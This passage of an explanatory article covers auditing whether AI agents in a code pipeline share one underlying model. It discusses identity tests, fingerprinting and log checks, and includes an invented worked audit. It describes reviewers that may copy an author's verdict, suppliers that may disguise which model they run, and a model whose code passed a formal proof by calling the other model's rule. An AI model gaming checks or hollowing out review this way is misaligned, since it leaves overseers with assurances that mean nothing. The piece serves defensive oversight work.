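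The test is inexpensive, at less than $0.16 plus two to eight minutes on one graphics processor for 200 requests. But it requires a local copy of Model A, so if Model A is closed, only its developer can run the test.

A supplier may also try to disguise which model it is running. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) argues that detection methods based only on style or behaviour are not very robust against realistic substitution strategies. It proposes checking the reasoning summaries that some services display, since outside customers often see little else.

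### Fingerprints and shared mistakes

If the company's reviewer is a further-trained copy of Model A, an equality test may correctly report that the two differ. The auditor would still want to know that they are related, and *fingerprinting* addresses this need. *AdaptPrint* (2026) defines a fingerprint as a set of traits that a model already has and that distinguish it from others. It differs from a watermark, which is a signal that someone adds on purpose.

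*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) tests whether a suspect model descends from a given base model, including through further training or compression. The method's false-negative rate is the share of true descendants it misses, and its false-positive rate is the share of unrelated models it wrongly identifies as descendants. This distinction between descendants and unrelated models is the right one for a company that treats each model family as a single party.

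The newer method, *SetPrint* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026), makes small changes to each question and records how both models' answers change. If one model descends from the other, their answers should change in similar ways. The method beat earlier ones of its type on a standard benchmark, but a company can't tell from that ranking how often a match would be wrong in its own case. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) adds that fingerprints from answers alone are less reliable than those from a model's internals.

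An auditor could also look for shared mistakes, using a measure such as CAPA, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance between two models. This is a poor test of whether the same model fills two roles, because different models also share many mistakes, and Song found that separate sessions of one model share only some of their findings.

The company ultimately cares about how many faults get past both agents, and shared mistakes are better evidence of that than matching weights. If review-agent misses most of the faults that dev-agent misses, the company has a problem whether or not their weights match. If a test shows that they do match, the company still needs to measure how many faults both agents miss.

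### What the logs can show

An auditor can look for overlap in work the agents have finished by using a log of who did what to each item. For each change, the auditor lists every account that wrote, edited, approved or merged it, and replaces each account with the model behind it. The auditor then flags for closer review any change on which one model did two jobs that should be separate.

Other entries can reveal overlap even when the model is unknown:

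- If the author and the reviewer have the same session number, the "reviewer" had the author's conversation in front of it.
- If somebody edited the change after the approval, nobody reviewed the final version.
- If the reviewer's comments repeat the author's notes word for word, the reviewer may have copied its verdict.

The auditor needs full transcripts for the last of these. By default, Codex keeps the transcripts of its automatic reviews in a folder on the user's computer, according to OpenAI. A company should copy them somewhere the agents can't write to.

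Song audited the session records and excluded a run of copied findings that the audit exposed. The audit also showed that the 360 reviews by Claude contained no raw output, because the program that ran them had transcribed the results into files. In several runs, all 30 files had the same time stamp. Song describes the remaining Claude records as unverified, because the absence of copied text does not show that they are genuine.

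### A proof that reused the other agent's work

Even a mathematical proof that two agents agree can be misleading. *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (Maji, 2026) describes such a case using Dafny, a programming language with a checker that can prove code meets a stated condition.

The task was to turn the entry requirements of clinical trials, such as a minimum age, into code. One model, the Specifier, read the text and wrote a formal rule for who may take part. A second, the Implementer, read the same text separately and wrote a program to decide whether a patient is eligible. The Dafny checker then tried to prove that the program and the rule always give the same answer. The Implementer received the names of the variables in the rule but not its thresholds, so a successful proof was supposed to show that two separate readings agreed.

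In one arrangement, GPT-4.1-mini wrote the rules and the weaker GPT-4.1-nano wrote the programs. Of 91 usable cases, 13 (14.3%) passed the checker. In one of those 13, the program called the Specifier's rule and returned its answer instead of working out eligibility itself. The proof was valid because the rule agrees with itself, but it involved no second reading of the text. If that case is not counted as agreement, the rate falls to 12 of 91, or 13.2%.

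Maji caught it with a structural check that searches the program for the name of the Specifier's rule. The check detects only direct calls, so it might miss a program that reaches the rule through another function.

An earlier version of the experiment had a less visible fault. Both models received the same list of facts, which a previous step had extracted from the text, so they had no chance to read the text differently. The results still looked excellent. The proof succeeded at the first attempt in 50 of 52 cases, and the checker caught every error that Maji planted in the rules.

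When GPT-4.1-mini filled both roles and read the original text twice, the two readings agreed in 59.3% of cases. Separate instances of one model can therefore disagree often, which gives a second reading some value. But the experiment had no answer key, so it does not show how many of the agreements were shared misreadings.

The same shortcut could occur in the code-change pipeline. Suppose review-agent writes a test to confirm that the payment software sends the right number of payments. If the test calls dev-agent's function to calculate the right number, it will pass even when the software pays twice. The log would show a new test by a different account and a successful result. To catch this, an auditor would have to read the test or search it for calls to the code it is meant to check.

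### A worked audit

Suppose the company still runs its original pipeline. According to its records, dev-agent and release-agent use Model A. It bought review-agent from an outside supplier, under a brand name, and doesn't know which model that agent uses. All the figures below are invented.

For each of four outcomes, the auditor finds the smallest group of accounts that can bring it about. The auditor reads the permissions and also tries other routes, such as looking for stray copies of the deployment key. The auditor then repeats the search, assuming that review-agent also runs on Model A.

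| Outcome | Smallest group | Parties by account | Parties if all agents run on Model A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy new payment code | dev-agent, review-agent, release-agent | 3 | 1 |
| Drop a required test | dev-agent, review-agent, release-agent | 3 | 1 |
| Withdraw a deployed change | release-agent | 1 | 1 |
| Raise the cap on total payments | dev-agent, finance manager | 2 | 2 |
| Average | | 2.25 | 1.25 |

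The agents cannot change the cap on their own because that requires the finance manager. Withdrawing a change takes one party whichever way the parties are counted, which may suit the company because it wants to undo mistakes quickly. The first two outcomes depend on what is inside review-agent.

The supplier does not answer at first, so the auditor runs a test. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) recommends fixing the prompts, settings, request format and the region the requests come from. The auditor should then collect repeated answers from each endpoint, and from a reference copy where one exists, and compare them with a two-sample test. Both endpoints in this case return probabilities, so the auditor uses the single-token method.

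Before testing review-agent, the auditor tries the method on pairs already known to share a model or not. The test wrongly finds a difference between dev-agent and release-agent, which share a model, in 5 of 100 runs. It wrongly finds no difference between dev-agent and Model B, which is from another developer, in 2 of 100 runs.

The auditor then compares dev-agent with review-agent, and the test finds no difference. If the auditor had thought beforehand that there was a one in five chance of a shared model, and that the alternative was something as distinct as Model B, the chance is now

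(0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.02) ≈ 92%

The answer depends heavily on which other model the supplier might be using. Suppose it might be the previous release of Model A, and the test fails to tell the two releases apart in 93 of 100 runs. The same result then leaves the chance at about 20%, where it started. This matters less to the company than it seems, because the older release would probably share many of Model A's blind spots and could share faults from its training.

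The auditor repeats the test two weeks later because a service can change its replicas, numerical formats or routing between tests, as *Ventor-QTest* notes. The result is the same, and after seeing it, the supplier confirms that review-agent runs on Model A. The auditor can now fill in the missing column of the account list and turn to the log.

| Change | Author | Approver | What the auditor finds |
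|---|---|---|---|
| 201 | dev-agent | review-agent | Two accounts and two sessions, but one model |
| 202 | dev-agent | review-agent | Both used the same session, so the reviewer saw the author's conversation |
| 203 | dev-agent, then review-agent | review-agent | The reviewer rewrote part of the change and then approved it |
| 204 | dev-agent | A human engineer | Two parties |

Change 203 breaks the rule that an approver must not be an author, even if the company treats each account as a separate party. The code host should have blocked the change, but the auditor finds that the host recorded only the first author. Change 202 went through because the platform reused a session to save money. The company can correct both faults in its settings without changing any model.

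Change 201, which resends payments after ten seconds, followed all of the company's written rules. The auditor reads review-agent's test and finds that the simulated bank always either replies or rejects the payment, so the test never covers a bank that accepts a payment but never replies. To check whether this is an isolated mistake, the auditor gives 40 faulty changes written by dev-agent to review-agent, a reviewer running on Model B, and an engineer. Review-agent misses 22, the Model B reviewer misses 13, and the engineer misses 9. Of the 22 that review-agent misses, the Model B reviewer catches 12 and the engineer catches 16.

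The auditor advises the company to have an engineer approve any change to the payment software, and to require in the supplier's contract that the supplier report any change of model. The company should also repeat the identity test every month, in case the supplier forgets to report a change.
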